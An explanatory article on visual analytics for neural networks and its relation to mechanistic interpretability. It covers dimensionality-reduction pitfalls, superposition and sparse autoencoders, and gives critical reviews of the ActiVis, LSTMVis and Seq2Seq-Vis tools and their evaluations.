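# Visual analytics of deep learning and its relation to mechanistic interpretability

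## What visual analytics is and what it looks at inside a neural network

Visual analytics is data analysis in which a person uses interactive visualizations linked to automatic computation. Since about 2016, information visualization researchers have applied it to deep learning. They build systems that display a neural network's internal numbers so that a person can work out what the network has learned or why it made a mistake. Most of this work appears at IEEE VIS, the main annual research conference on visualization, whose full papers are published in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* (TVCG). Visualization researchers use the name VIS4ML for the wider area of visualization research that supports machine learning. A largely separate group of researchers studies the same numbers under the name *mechanistic interpretability*. They try to explain a network's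 behaviour by the computations of its internal parts, and they test their explanations by intervening on those parts.

### A division of labour

Visual analytics predates the deep learning boom. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, described it as a way to help analysts with too much data of any kind. They recommended finding the best automatic algorithm for a task, establishing where it stops helping, and building an interactive display for the rest. One of their examples uses GPS records. A plot of all the raw positions is unreadable, so a database query first extracts the places where the moving objects stopped. A clustering algorithm then groups the stops into frequently visited places, and histograms show the hours and days when the stops occurred. A person can use the map and histograms to work out what role each place plays, which isn't in the records. What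 the person notices determines what the computer calculates next, and the cycle repeats. Keim and colleagues also warned that no display gives a neutral view of the data, since any representation favours one interpretation over others.

Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner (2012), in *Design Study Methodology*, use two scales to judge whether a problem needs a human analyst: how precisely someone can state the task, and how much of the necessary information is in the computer rather than in an expert's head. When the task is precise, like buying a train ticket, and the information is all in the computer, an algorithm should do the job. Every weight and intermediate number in a neural network is available in digital form, but "what has this network learned?" is a very vague task. The case for a human analyst rests on that vagueness, so it weakens whenever someone makes the question more precise. Sedlmair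 and colleagues accept this and regard a visualization project as a possible step towards full automation.

Their paper also defines the *design study*, a project in which visualization researchers work with users on a real problem, build a system for it and report what they learned. Many of the papers on deep learning take this form or a looser version of it. The researchers interview prospective users, condense the interviews into a numbered list of tasks, and design a system to support those tasks. The system nearly always has *coordinated views*, which are several displays of the same data, linked so that a selection in one updates the others. For example, clicking a dot in a scatter plot shows the sentence behind it in the next panel. The paper then ends with a *case study evaluation*, which describes how experts or the researchers reached insights with the system, usually without a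 comparison condition. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) follows this pattern with six tasks, six linked views and two usage scenarios, and adds a user study. However, its tasks came from the literature and existing tools, not from interviews.

A case study can show that someone learned something using a system, but not that they would have missed it with a plainer one. Sedlmair and colleagues accept informal expert feedback as a form of validation, alongside field studies after deployment. This is reasonable for vague tasks, which may have no correct answer to score against, but it often leaves readers with little evidence of how much the display contributed.

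### Neurons, channels, layers and activations

A *neuron* in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant called the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's *activation* for that input. A *layer* is a set of neurons that work in parallel, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer.

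Take a layer of three neurons that receives two numbers, and leave out the biases:

| Input | Neuron A, weights (1, −1) | Neuron B, weights (−1, 1) | Neuron C, weights (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |

For the first input, neuron B computes −2 + 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Each column of the table shows one neuron's activations across inputs, which can help us see what that neuron responds to. Each row shows the activations of all three neurons for one input, and we can treat it as a point in three-dimensional space. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), describes both readings, and most displays of activations use one or the other.

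Networks for images mostly use *channels*. A channel applies one small set of weights at every position of the image, so its output is a grid of numbers. For example, if the weights compute "right pixel minus left pixel", a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 produces 0, 1, 0, and the 1 marks where dark turns to light. Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and carry a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Researchers call this list the residual stream because each layer adds its output to it. In Gemma-2-2b, the small Google model that Li and colleagues use, the list has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. That makes nearly 60,000 numbers for every token, too many to read in a table.

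### Feature visualization and dimensionality reduction

For vision networks, a picture can summarize a column of the table. *Feature visualization* means synthesizing an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes the procedure, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Constraints, such as small shifts and rotations between steps and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, keep the image from becoming meaningless speckle. The method became widely known through *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill* about the image classifier GoogLeNet. According to the Google Research blog post that announced it, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.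 The pictures depend on the constraints as well as on the network, and they show what drives a unit's activation to an extreme that ordinary photographs may seldom produce.

*Dimensionality reduction* treats the rows as high-dimensional points and places them in two dimensions while trying to keep similar points close together. Hohman and colleagues call it the most common technique for showing such data. The usual algorithms are t-SNE and UMAP. For each point *i*, t-SNE assigns every other point *j* a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between them and σ is a width that the algorithm adjusts for each point *i*. Dividing by the sum of the weights turns them into probabilities of being a neighbour. The perplexity setting controls roughly how many neighbours count. The algorithm then computes similar probabilities for the dots on the page and moves the dots to make the two sets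 of probabilities match as closely as it can.

Because of that division, adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, and the factor cancels. If points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 makes them 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become about 31.6 and 31.8. The groups are now barely separated in the data, but the plot still shows them as clearly as before. Bergam and colleagues proved that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could equally have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters, and they constructed a weakly clustered data set that produces the same plot as a real data set of 2,638 cells. t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist.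 When they added a single point at the centre of a data set with two clear clusters, the clusters disappeared from the plot.

The plots still have some value. The impostor data keep the order of each point's neighbours, and earlier theorems guarantee that round, well-separated clusters in the data will appear as clusters in the plot. Inferring clusters in the data from clusters in the plot is unsafe, especially where all the distances in the data are nearly equal, as they often are with very many dimensions. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that t-SNE and UMAP are still the most suitable techniques for finding clusters, but repeats the advice not to read the gaps between clusters as distances in either. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends that analysts confirm by experiment whatever they think they have seen. A cluster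 in a plot of activations is therefore a hypothesis about the network that needs checking against the original activations.

### Features, circuits and the test by intervention

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the same table of activations but has the narrower aim of explaining how the network computes its answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), which claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits recur across models.

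*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *feature* as a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. In practice, a feature is usually a direction, meaning a fixed proportion between the activations of the neurons. A *circuit* is a part of the network's computation, drawn as a graph, whose pieces together produce some behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after the tokens A B C A B. In a small model, one component records at each position which token came before it. At the second B, a later component uses these records to find the position that follows the first B, which holds C, and promotes C as the next token. An *attribution graph* is a graph of internal units joined by their estimated influence, though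 the visualization system Summit (2019) and the company Anthropic (2025) use the term for different objects.

Researchers test whether such an account is more than plausible by *intervention*, which means changing an internal activation and observing what happens to the output. The components are necessary if disabling them breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is disabled. Barez and colleagues report that circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. Even so, this standard is stricter than the one most displays meet. A display showing that a neuron activates on every sentence about birds establishes only a correlation, and the network may not use that neuron when it writes about birds.

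### Why single neurons became doubtful, and what replaced them

Neurons are the obvious parts to study, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron in a vision network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a finding by Szegedy and colleagues, from as early as 2013, that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

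The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in a network small enough to understand completely. They trained the network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

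Storing five features in two neurons, as directions toward the corners of a pentagon, makes the features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a threshold of 0.31 removes the readings along the neighbours. But if both neighbours are present and the first feature is not, the reading along its direction is 0.62, which passes the threshold and gives a false alarm. The scheme therefore works well only when features are rare enough that such collisions seldom happen. Each neuron also helps store at least four of the five features, so a person who inspects one neuron at a time will see a jumble of features, however good the display.

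Researchers have not settled whether large language models really work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Whatever the cause, a polysemantic neuron is a poor unit of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues find that whole layers and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) are no better.

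The most common replacement is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let *x* be the list of activations at one place in the model. The encoder turns it into a longer list *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

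Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two biases b to make the following quantity small, on average over a great deal of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity in *z*, which pushes most of its entries to exactly zero, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, called an *SAE feature*, which ideally stands for one concept. In the pentagon, the second feature alone activates both neurons, with values (0.31, 0.95). A good SAE would encode this as *z* = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). For Gemma-2-2b, the SAEs that Li and colleagues use expand 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features. That is too many to name by hand, so researchers rely on *automated explanations*, short descriptions of a neuron or SAE feature that a language model writes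 from examples that activate it.

SAE features are generally easier to interpret than neurons, but they are learned in training, and Barez and colleagues list several ways that training can go wrong. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary may never activate. A feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a feature for that word has absorbed its role. Two runs on the same data with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A map of SAE features can therefore contain artefacts from both the dictionary and the projection used to lay the features out on the screen.

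Readers can assess any system that displays the inside of a network by asking what the software computes before it displays anything, and what the user does that the software could not have done alone. The harder question is whether the evaluation showed that the two together produced a better model, a correct prediction about the network's behaviour, or an expert's report of having learned something.

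## ActiVis: comparing neuron activations across groups of inputs at Facebook

ActiVis is an interactive system that displays a neural network's activations for single inputs and for user-defined groups of inputs. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built it for engineers and data scientists at Facebook. Two of the four authors worked for the company, and Minsuk Kahng, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, did the work while at Facebook. The team therefore had regular access to the system's intended users and to the models those users were training, which many design studies lack.

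### What the engineers asked for

The project began in April 2016, and the design in the paper took twelve months to develop. During that time, the team held participatory design sessions, in which more than 15 future users (engineers, researchers and data scientists from several Facebook teams) helped plan the system.

These people trained their models on FBLearner Flow, Facebook's internal machine learning platform. A user picks a ready-made workflow, fills in settings such as the location of the training data, and gets a trained model without writing any code. According to Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow* (2016), more than a quarter of the company's engineers used the platform, but fewer than 150 people had written workflows for it. Most users were therefore training models that someone else had designed, and many probably had only a vague idea of what was inside them. When training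 finished, the platform gave them overall scores such as accuracy, along with a few other statistics.

In the sessions, people described two ways of making sense of a model. Some followed a single input through it, often one from a personal collection of test cases whose right answers they knew. This works well for a readable input such as a sentence, but badly for an article that the model receives as thousands of numerical features. For such data, people preferred to compare groups of inputs, such as articles on different topics or from different dates.

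Kahng and colleagues drew six needs from what they heard. The system had to accept text, images and numerical features, sometimes all in one model. It had to handle training sets of billions of rows and architectures that branch and merge. It also had to work with many kinds of model, because nobody would maintain a tool that needed new code whenever an engineer changed a layer. Finally, users wanted to define groups to suit their task and to see groups and single inputs side by side. Earlier tools only partly met these needs. For example, CNNVis, a system for image networks, averaged activations over all the images in a class, but users could not add their own inputs.

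### From the computation graph to a single question

The paper explains the interface through an imaginary user called Susan. She has trained a small convolutional network to sort a public data set of 5,500 questions into six categories, such as location, number and description. The network works like the image networks described earlier, except that it applies its weights to runs of neighbouring words instead of neighbouring pixels.

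ActiVis first shows the user the *computation graph*, a map of the model in which data flows from left to right. Dark rectangles stand for operations, such as a convolution, and circles stand for the arrays of numbers that pass between them. The graph often has more than 100 nodes, so users can zoom and pan. A more compact convention, which Google's TensorFlow made popular, draws only the operations as nodes and uses the connecting lines for the data. ActiVis gives the data arrays their own nodes because users need to find and click them.

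Susan clicks the last hidden layer because her experience with other models suggests that it matters most for performance. This opens the *neuron activation matrix*. Each column is a neuron, each row is an input or a group of inputs, and the circle where they cross is darker when the activation is stronger. The matrix starts with one row for each of the six categories. Users can sort the columns by their values in any row. Sorting by the location row makes its circles run from dark to light, and any other row that fades the same way has a similar activation pattern.

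The *projected view*, next to the matrix, is a t-SNE plot with one dot per question, coloured by true category. When Susan points at a row of the matrix, the plot highlights the members of that group, and when she clicks a dot, that question becomes a new row in the matrix. In her example, the six category rows look clearly different, but dots of different colours are mixed together in the plot, so she suspects that the model is misclassifying some questions. The mixing is only a hint of this, because a t-SNE plot can hide groups as well as exaggerate them.

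Susan can check it in the *instance selection panel*, which doesn't depend on the projection. Each question is a small square in a row for its true category, with the model's correct answers on the left and its errors on the right. The fill colour shows the true category and the border colour shows the predicted one. She finds that the model misclassified many number questions, often as "description". She points at the squares to read these questions and notices that they often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?". She adds two correctly classified number questions and two misclassified ones to the matrix, where their patterns differ sharply. She then groups all the questions that start with "What is". The group's row shows no clear pattern, so she concludes that the model hasn't learned to tell different kinds of "What is" question apart, and she trains new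 models that look at longer runs of words.

The team arrived at this layout after engineers had tried two earlier versions. The first displayed every layer at once, but it showed groups as dots and only one input at a time, as a background colour, so engineers couldn't compare two inputs. The second gave inputs and groups the same kind of row, which made that comparison possible, but it drew a separate matrix for every operation in the model. With close to a hundred operations, the screen was overwhelming, and engineers said they usually cared about only a few. The team then moved the architecture into its own panel and displayed activations only for the nodes that a user selects.

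### What an average reveals and what it hides

The central idea of ActiVis is to treat a group of inputs as if it were one input. The software averages each neuron's activations over the group. This gives one number per neuron, just as a single input does, so groups and individual inputs can be rows in the same matrix.

Suppose that a layer has four neurons and that a user defines two groups, questions containing "where" and questions containing "how many", with three questions in each:

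| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where", question 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Where", question 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Where", question 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average for "where" | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "How many", question 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "How many", question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "How many", question 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average for "how many" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

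ActiVis computes all the averages with one matrix multiplication. Let A be the table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Let S be a table with a row for each input and a column for each group, containing a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The product SᵀA contains each group's totals, which here are (12, 0, 6, 6) and (3, 0, 6, 6). Dividing each group's totals by its number of questions gives the averages. An input can belong to several groups, since its row in S can contain more than one 1.

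On average, neuron 1 responds four times as strongly to "where" questions as to "how many" questions, and neuron 2's activation is zero for both. If the layer uses a ReLU, neuron 2 must have been zero for every question in both groups, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

The averages for neurons 3 and 4 are misleading because they are the same in both groups, even though the neurons respond to the two groups differently. Every "where" question activates both neurons moderately, while every "how many" question activates one of them strongly and the other not at all. The network divides the "how many" questions into two kinds, and the average row for that group doesn't resemble either kind.

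Showing the spread of each neuron's activations would reveal that neuron 3 varies a lot among the "how many" questions, but not that neurons 3 and 4 are never active together. If the three questions had activated the two neurons with strengths (6, 3), (0, 3) and (0, 0), each neuron would have the same average and spread as before, even though the first question would activate both. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than averages, and the team first tried adding variances and distributions for each neuron. Other researchers warned that such summaries could mislead because they might miss patterns across many neurons, so the team added the t-SNE plot. In a larger version of the example, the plot would probably show the "how many" questions as two clumps, which the user could check by adding a few questions from each clump to the matrix.

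Susan's last step has the same problem. Her "What is" group mixes description questions, number questions and others, so its average row could show no clear pattern even if the network separated these categories perfectly. The blurred row is therefore weak evidence that the network confuses them. A better test would be to split the group by true category and compare the resulting rows, which ActiVis allows because users can define groups by text, label, predicted category or any numerical feature. If the rows for the group's number questions and description questions looked alike, her conclusion would be much better supported. The errors she counted in the instance panel are better evidence than the average.

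The matrix also shows only the groups that users have defined. A neuron that is dark in the location row may respond just as strongly to another kind of question that has no row, and superposition would make such cases common. One engineer suggested that ActiVis should propose interesting groups itself, which Kahng and colleagues left for future work. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an article in *Distill*, groups activations without asking the user to choose the groups. It lays a grid over a two-dimensional projection of activations, averages the activations within each cell, and estimates which class each average supports most. This can reveal groups that nobody had in mind, but distortions in the projection affect which activations are grouped together, and the groups may not match any question an engineer needs to answer.

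The atlas's estimate of class support also addresses how activations affect category scores, which ActiVis leaves out. In a typical classifier, each neuron in the last hidden layer adds its activation times a weight to the score of each category. A neuron can be very active on number questions and still have almost no influence on the number score if its weight for that category is close to zero. The ActiVis matrix shows activations but not these weights. Users can see which neurons are associated with a category, but they can't change an activation to test whether the prediction depends on it.

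### Running at Facebook's scale

Averaging also makes large data sets manageable. For a layer of 100 neurons and 5 million inputs, the full table of activations has 500 million entries, but a table of averages for ten groups has only 1,000. Computing the averages takes time proportional to the number of inputs and, according to Kahng and colleagues, about as long as testing the model. They tested ActiVis on data sets including one with 5 million training examples, and say it can handle any data that FBLearner Flow supports, including data sets with billions of rows.

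Individual inputs don't shrink in this way, so the instance panel displays a sample of about 1,000 by default. Users can make sure the sample includes their own test cases. This suited the people in the design sessions, who mostly cared about a few familiar examples. But a sample of 1,000 from a billion rows will contain few or no examples of a rare kind of error unless the user already knows to ask for them.

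The team saved further computation by preparing activations for only a few nodes. A model can have hundreds, and storing activations for all of them would take too much time and space. A workflow's developer lists the nodes users are likely to want, such as the last hidden layer, and users can request others through the FBLearner Flow interface.

A developer connects a model to ActiVis by adding three function calls to the training code. After that, anyone who trains the model on FBLearner Flow gets a link that opens ActiVis in the browser. Developers can also write their own rules for grouping inputs, which is useful for images and sound. For example, they could run an object detector over a set of photographs and group the ones that contain a dog.

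Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that ActiVis doesn't respond immediately when a user creates a new group, because it has to load the data set into memory and check every input against the user's condition. They gave this low priority because users usually had their groups ready in advance. The delay is fine for routine checks, but it slows down exploration when a user, like Susan, notices something and wants to follow it up at once. They also acknowledge that ActiVis works only with classifiers, and only at nodes where the number of neurons is the same for every input. Layers that produce a separate list of activations for each word, which are common in today's language models, don't qualify because longer texts produce more numbers.

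### What three employees did with it

The team evaluated ActiVis with three Facebook employees, given the pseudonyms Bob, Dave and Carol. Each took part in one 60-minute session. The team asked about their usual work for the first 20 minutes and then introduced ActiVis. The employees then used it to explore their own text classification models and data while thinking aloud.

Bob, a software engineer with expertise in language processing, was working on models that detect a user's intentions. From "I need a ride", for example, such a model is meant to recognize that the writer needs transport. Bob knew that his model relied on convolutions and was curious about how they worked, so he started with the computation graph and found out where the model pads its inputs to a standard length. He then looked at the output of the convolution and saw that certain words activated it strongly, while others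 he had expected to matter had little effect. Kahng and colleagues say this helped him identify words that might be more useful for classification.

Dave, a newer engineer, worked on the same problem but was mainly interested in preparing training data. The paper reports little about his session except that he, like Bob, had his own test cases and liked being able to compare them with other inputs.

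Carol, a data scientist with a doctorate in language processing, came closest to improving a model. She added many inputs to the matrix and noticed that some texts with very different content produced surprisingly similar activations, and that some neurons never activated. She suspected that different training parameters would give a better model and decided to change them. The paper doesn't report whether she did or what the result was.

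A program of a few lines could have listed Carol's inactive neurons. By the standard that Sedlmair and colleagues propose, "which neurons never activate?" is precise enough to answer without a human analyst. The display may still have been valuable if it led her to a question she wouldn't otherwise have asked, but we can't tell from a session without a comparison. It is also unclear how useful the discovery was. A neuron that is always at zero adds nothing to the output, so removing it makes the model smaller without changing its predictions. Retraining with other settings might make the predictions more accurate, but one would have to test the retrained model to know.

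The paper also includes a usage scenario, which the team wrote after talking to several Facebook researchers and engineers about how they might use ActiVis. In it, a research scientist named Alice works on ranking models, which decide what content to recommend. She sees that many neurons have activations close to zero, trains new models with fewer neurons, and finds that some of them perform better. The scenario gives no measurements and isn't one of the paper's three case studies.

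The sessions therefore support only the conclusion that three people with relevant skills could use ActiVis on their own models after a short introduction, and that they noticed things they considered useful. The paper has no evidence that ActiVis improved a model. Such evidence is often missing in this field. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers, including the one on ActiVis, and found that only 19 described or measured the effect of a user's action on the machine learning process. Kahng and colleagues seem to have been aware of the gap, since they planned a longitudinal study of how ActiVis affected model training at Facebook.

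### What became of the tool

No results from that study appear to have been published. The trade publication The Next Platform described ActiVis as in production use, and a Georgia Tech news item from September 2018 said that it was deployed at Facebook. A later Oregon State University biography of Kahng lists it among the technologies the company deployed, and co-author Polo Chau's Georgia Tech web page still describes it as deployed on Meta's platform. None of these sources says how many people used it or how often. The figure of a quarter of Facebook's engineers refers to FBLearner Flow as a whole, and a link that appears after every training run can be easy to ignore.

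Deployment is still better evidence of usefulness than three one-hour sessions, because it means Facebook thought the system was worth connecting to a platform its engineers relied on. In 2017 Andrews, one of the Facebook co-authors, also presented ActiVis to machine learning researchers in an invited talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

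Facebook later published other tools for inspecting networks, though it is unclear whether any of them replaced ActiVis. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) presented an open-source library of algorithms that estimate how much each input feature, neuron or layer contributed to a prediction, which the ActiVis matrix does not show. *Probing Embedding Spaces in Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Alsallakh and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an interactive display for comparing activations across layers and models. Its users explore directions in activation space that the software finds by statistical analysis, so they don't have to examine neurons one at a time.

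## LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis: testing guesses about the hidden states of language models

ActiVis can't handle layers that produce a separate list of activations for every word, but two other systems can display them. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented LSTMVis, a tool for models that read or predict sequences. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) followed with a debugging tool for translation and similar tasks. Both systems were built before transformers, the architecture of today's language models, took over from recurrent networks.

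A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which it updates with each new word. It predicts the next word from this list, so any information it uses from earlier in the text must be stored there. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a variant that retains information over longer stretches of text. It keeps a second list, the cell state, which Strobelt and colleagues found easier to work with. They call both lists hidden states.

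### Selecting a phrase and finding its matches

LSTMVis draws each dimension of the hidden state as a line along the text, with the line's height at each word showing the dimension's value there. Several hundred lines are hard to read together, so the user starts with the words. She picks a phrase with some property, such as being a noun phrase, and guesses that some dimensions track that property. She then drags across the phrase and sets a threshold, and the software selects every dimension that stays at or above the threshold for the whole phrase.

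Here are invented values for a network with four dimensions. The user has selected "the old dog".

| Dimension | We | fed | the | old | dog | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the software selects dimensions 1, 2 and 4, but not dimension 3, which is high only at "the". At 0.5, it would select only dimension 1. Dimension 2 is high throughout the sentence and probably has little to do with the phrase. The user can remove it by extending a slider to the left, which adds the condition that a dimension must be below the threshold at "fed". With the threshold at 0.3, this leaves dimensions 1 and 4.

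The software then applies the same rule to other passages in the data set and ranks them by how many of the selected dimensions stay on. If two passages tie, it puts the one with fewer additional active dimensions first, and it breaks any remaining ties by length. Suppose dimensions 1 and 4 stay on during "a red car", dimensions 1, 3 and 4 during "my sister", and dimensions 3 and 4 during "ran home". The first two passages both share dimensions 1 and 4 with the selection, but "a red car" ranks higher because "my sister" also has dimension 3 on. "Ran home" comes last because it shares only dimension 4. Since the data sets typically contain more than a million words, the software scores only passages in which a minimum number of the selected dimensions are on.

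The user sees the 50 best matches, shaded to show the overlap at each word. She can add a second display of the same passages, coloured by annotations such as parts of speech. If she guessed "noun phrase" and the annotations show a mixture of phrase types, she should revise the guess or drop it.

### Parentheses, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried LSTMVis on an artificial language whose structure they knew. Its only symbols are parentheses and the digits 0 to 4. Parentheses must match and can nest at most four deep, and each digit must equal its nesting depth, as in "0 ( 1 ( 2 2 ) 1 ) 0". They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 dimensions to predict the next symbol. The lines in the display moved mainly at parentheses. When they selected "( 4", the start of a stretch at the fourth level, several dimensions stayed on, and the same dimensions were also on during other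 nearby stretches at that depth.

This is a useful check that the display can reveal a pattern that ought to be there. Strobelt and colleagues present it as confirming earlier work on recurrent networks, a form of validation that Subramonyam and Hullman also found in a few other papers. But knowing the rule of a language doesn't tell us how a network follows it. At depth four, the only digit that can come next is 4, and no further parenthesis can open. A dimension that is on at depth four could represent the depth or either of these consequences, and the matches would look the same in each case. A network may also follow the rule without any part that visibly represents it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proved that in transformers that generalize well on nested parentheses, neither the attention patterns nor the individual components need to encode the nesting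 structure.

The second example uses ordinary English. The researchers trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 dimensions on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles. They selected "a very marked improvement", and all the matches they show are noun phrases, although these begin with different words. Selecting "has invited" produced the beginnings of various verb phrases. The researchers had trained the network only to predict the next word, not to recognize phrase types.

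Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis" but offers clues for further analysis. They therefore worked outside the tool to record which dimensions stayed on for every multi-word noun phrase and verb phrase in the annotated text. They plotted these patterns with principal component analysis, which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most, and the two types of phrase fell into largely separate regions. This is better evidence than the matches because it includes the phrases that would never have reached the top 50.

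For the third example, the researchers trained a network on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some single dimensions turned on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. In text, the researchers rarely found single dimensions with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. This fits the later doubts about single neurons and is a good reason for LSTMVis to search with sets of dimensions.

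### Following a mistranslation through five stages

LSTMVis helps a user ask what a hidden state represents. Seq2Seq-Vis is for someone who has a wrong output and wants to know which part of the model produced it. Strobelt and colleagues divide a translation model into five stages:

1. The encoder turns each source word into a vector that also reflects the words around it.
2. The decoder keeps a state for the translation produced so far.
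3. Attention compares the decoder's state with each encoded source word and gives the most relevant words the largest weights.
4. The prediction stage assigns a probability to every possible next word.
5. Beam search extends several partial translations at once and keeps the K most probable at each step.

The main example in Seq2Seq-Vis is a German sentence about journeys that begin "when it gets dark in the streets". The model's translation ends "when it gets to the streets", omitting "dark" (German *dunkel*). The user examines the stages of translation one at a time.

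For the encoder, Seq2Seq-Vis retrieves the 20 closest states from a stored set of 50,000 training sentences. Most neighbours of *dunkel* are other uses or variations of the word, so the encoder seems to have represented it properly. The neighbours of the decoder's states at "gets" and "streets" come from sentences where "dark", "darker" or "darkness" follows, so the decoder seems ready to produce the word. A thick line in the attention display connects the position after "gets" to *dunkel*. The prediction display then shows "to" with a slightly higher probability than "dark", and the search tree has no branch containing "dark". When the user clicks on "dark" to force the model to choose it, the model completes the sentence correctly.

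Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was too narrow. In a made-up example, "to" has a probability of 0.40 and "dark" 0.38, but the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "to" and 0.9 after "dark". The complete translations then score 0.20 and 0.34, but a search that keeps only one option discards "dark" at the first step and misses the better translation. They say that a larger K would probably have solved the problem but don't report trying one, which would have been the most direct test. Forcing the word shows that the model can finish the sentence once it has "dark", but doesn't by itself show whether the search was too narrow or the prediction stage gave "dark" too little probability.

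The idea of looking up training examples came from older translation software. In an interview for VentureBeat's *IBM, Harvard develop tool to tackle black box problem in AI translation*, Strobelt compared debugging those systems to using a phone book, because a developer could look up the rule behind an error and fix it. Nearest neighbours are a loose substitute for those rules. They are the training examples that the model represents most similarly to the input, and may not be the ones that caused the mistake.

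### Which operations are interventions

Seq2Seq-Vis has several "what if" edits. A user can replace a source word, either by typing or by choosing from words that the model represents similarly. She can change the attention weights for one output word by clicking on the source words that should count for more. She can also force the beginning of the translation or pick a different word from the list of likely predictions. The system then shows the new result beside the old one. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Seq2Seq-Vis*, describe these edits as a way to test causal relationships, which is right, but they test different ones:

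| Operation | What the user changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Matching passages in LSTMVis | Nothing in the model | A correlation between hidden states and a property of the text |
| Nearest neighbours in Seq2Seq-Vis | Nothing in the model | Which stored examples have similar states |
| Replacing a source word | The input | The effect of that word, but not which internal part carried it |
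| Redirecting attention | Internal weights | The effect of attention at that position |
| Forcing an output word | An intermediate decision | The effect of that choice on the words that follow |

Only redirecting attention is an intervention in the strict sense, because it changes an internal activation. Forcing a word comes close because it changes the decoder's next input, but it doesn't alter the calculations up to that point. Neither system lets the user change the hidden state itself, so neither can directly test a hypothesis about what a hidden dimension does. ConceptViz, a much later system, lets users make this kind of edit to SAE features.

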